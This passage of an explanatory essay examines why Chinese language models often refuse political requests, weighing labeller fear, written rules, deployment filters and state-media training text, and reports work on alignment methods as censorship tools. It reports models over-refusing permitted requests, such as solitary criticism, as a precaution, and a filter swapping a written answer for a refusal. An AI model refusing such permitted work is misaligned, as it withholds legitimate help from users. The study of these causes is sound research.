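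| Engineers' choices | Engineers wrote refusals of such requests and trained the model to imitate them |
| Labellers' views | Labellers sincerely thought official channels were the proper way to complain |
| Labellers' fear | Labellers preferred the detailed plan but were afraid to choose it |

All six predict help in Canada and refusal in China, so the refusal doesn't favour any of them. Bayes' rule expresses this exactly. For fear and written rules, for example,

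odds after the audit = odds before the audit × P(refusal | fear) / P(refusal | rules)

If fear and rules would each produce a refusal 86% of the time, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. Repeating the question a thousand times would not help, because each repetition multiplies the odds by 1 again. In a real model, several causes probably act together, which makes it even harder to estimate the share due to labellers.

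The Chinese models' frequent refusals to help organise support for the government are slightly more informative. Labellers' sincere political views don't explain these refusals well, because labellers who support the government would have little reason to reject such help. A better explanation is a rule or filter that treats all political organising as risky, and threats to social stability are among the risks listed in China's labelling standard and its companion. But fear could also explain the refusals, since a nervous labeller may think that any gathering the authorities did not arrange could get her into trouble.

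The refusals also don't seem to come from misunderstanding the requests. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests by whether they involved organising others. The three models that completed the task classified solitary criticism as not involving this 95% of the time, although the Chinese models had often refused to help with such criticism in the main experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may be refusing too much as a precaution, because the penalty for allowing a forbidden answer is greater than the penalty for blocking a permitted one. Training models to avoid other kinds of harm may also have made them refuse political requests. They note that their design can't distinguish these explanations from each other or from an effect of the training text.

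### What pre-training text can do

Of the possible causes of differences between these models, training text has the best evidence. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, up to 24% had matches.

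To test the effect, the researchers gave a Llama 2 model extra pre-training on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary Chinese web text. Each version then went through the same standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 documents of scripted news, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model's answer was yes, while the answer from the model trained on the most scripted news was that China is a democracy. Because post-training was the same for every version, labellers' influence can't explain why scripted news had the largest effect.

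Commercial models show a similar pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They found the Chinese answers more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that did not concern China. Waight and colleagues then examined 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English.

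Frightened labellers could produce the same pattern across countries. If nearly everyone who speaks Turkmen lives in Turkmenistan, the people who label Turkmen answers probably live there too. A government that controls the press may also frighten people who judge political texts. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies could be explained in other ways, but argue that media control best explains all the studies together. The Llama experiment directly supports their explanation, while the fear explanation lacks such direct support.

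Training on state media is a much weaker explanation for refusals. Waight and colleagues found that OpenAI's models could complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, so those models had probably learned from such text. Yet in Pan and Xu's audit, OpenAI's models refused almost nothing. Chinese models may have learned from much more of this text, but a refusal rate of 36% or 60% probably requires something developers added later.

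### Evidence that would separate the causes

Researchers could learn much more by comparing versions of the same model, or labels collected under different conditions:

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Base model and finished model | Pre-training text from everything later |
| Finished model before and after preference training | Example answers from preference labels |
| Downloaded model and the company's online service | Deployment filters |
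| Labels collected with and without a guideline | Written rules |
| Labels given under a name and in private | Fear |

The first comparison needs some care, because a base model may ignore a request altogether. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how probable a model finds two prepared answers. Let y₁ be a practical plan for the petition and y₂ a referral to official channels. The effect of everything after pre-training is

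shift = log [ π(y₁) / π(y₂) ] − log [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ]

where π gives the finished model's probabilities and π₀ the base model's. Suppose the base model finds the plan twice as probable as the referral, and the finished model finds it only a twentieth as probable. The shift is ln(0.05) − ln(2), or about −3.7, so later training turned the model against the plan. If the base model already found the plan a twentieth as probable, the shift would be zero and pre-training text would be a sufficient explanation.

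According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, Rozado found that most chat models lean left on political tests, while their base versions are comparatively neutral. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, concludes that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it. This is consistent with the Llama experiment, which shows that state media can change a model's answers but doesn't show how much of the bias in existing models comes from state media.

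Even if post-training causes a difference between models, the labellers may not be responsible. In Ryan and colleagues' study of English dialects, supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect than preference training. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need a company to release the labels and its model from just before preference training. Even then, they would need experiments on the labellers to separate the effects of rules, sincere opinions and fear.

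There is direct evidence of filters. Liu and colleagues sometimes received a message that a company's platform had blocked their request, which they counted as a refusal. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. The model had already produced the answer, so evidently neither its pre-training text nor its labellers had prevented it.

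The two small open-weight models in Liu and colleagues' study refused an average of 37% of requests about China and 22% of those about other places. Anyone can download such models and run them without the developer's filters, so this gap suggests that some of the caution lies in the models themselves, not only in the filters. But one model is American and the other Chinese, and the published averages do not show how much each contributed to the gap.

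### Alignment methods as tools for censors

Alignment methods, such as RLHF, are techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that these methods work equally well for censorship. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. They call it misuse when a government or company uses these methods to violate human rights, or to serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision to do so.

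They identify three stages at which a developer can intervene. Removing text before pre-training has the deepest effect, because the model never learns the information, but it is expensive. Filters and hidden instructions at deployment are cheap and quick to change but leave the model's knowledge intact. Post-training falls between the two. A developer can choose labellers who already agree with it and brief them carefully, or write the preferred values into guidelines that another AI model applies. Using guidelines this way requires no human preference labels, so a government could get an obedient model even if every labeller in the country was honest.

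As evidence that this is already happening, Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If the reports are accurate, engineers may be training models directly on these refusals, which would explain many of the audit results even if labellers played no part.

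The strongest objection, which Ball and Hackemann discuss themselves, is that governments don't need alignment methods to censor AI. They can ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. Waight and colleagues' findings support this objection, since a government that controls the press can influence even foreign models it doesn't regulate. If so, better alignment research would add little to a government's ability to censor AI.

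The reply underestimates what a censor gains from precise control. Banning a model also deprives a country of the model's help with medicine, engineering and business. A government that can have companies remove only the political answers keeps those benefits, and more precise alignment methods let it keep more of them. This doesn't mean researchers should stop improving the methods. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping because the same methods keep models from helping criminals and terrorists, and will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision.

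They propose standard tests for political censorship in many countries, and want companies to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. The tests would measure censorship more consistently but, like the audits above, would be limited to examining a model's answers. The data would be more useful for studying labellers. An auditor with access to Kimi's preference labels could check whether labellers had ever compared a plan for a petition with a referral to official channels, and what their guidelines had told them to choose.
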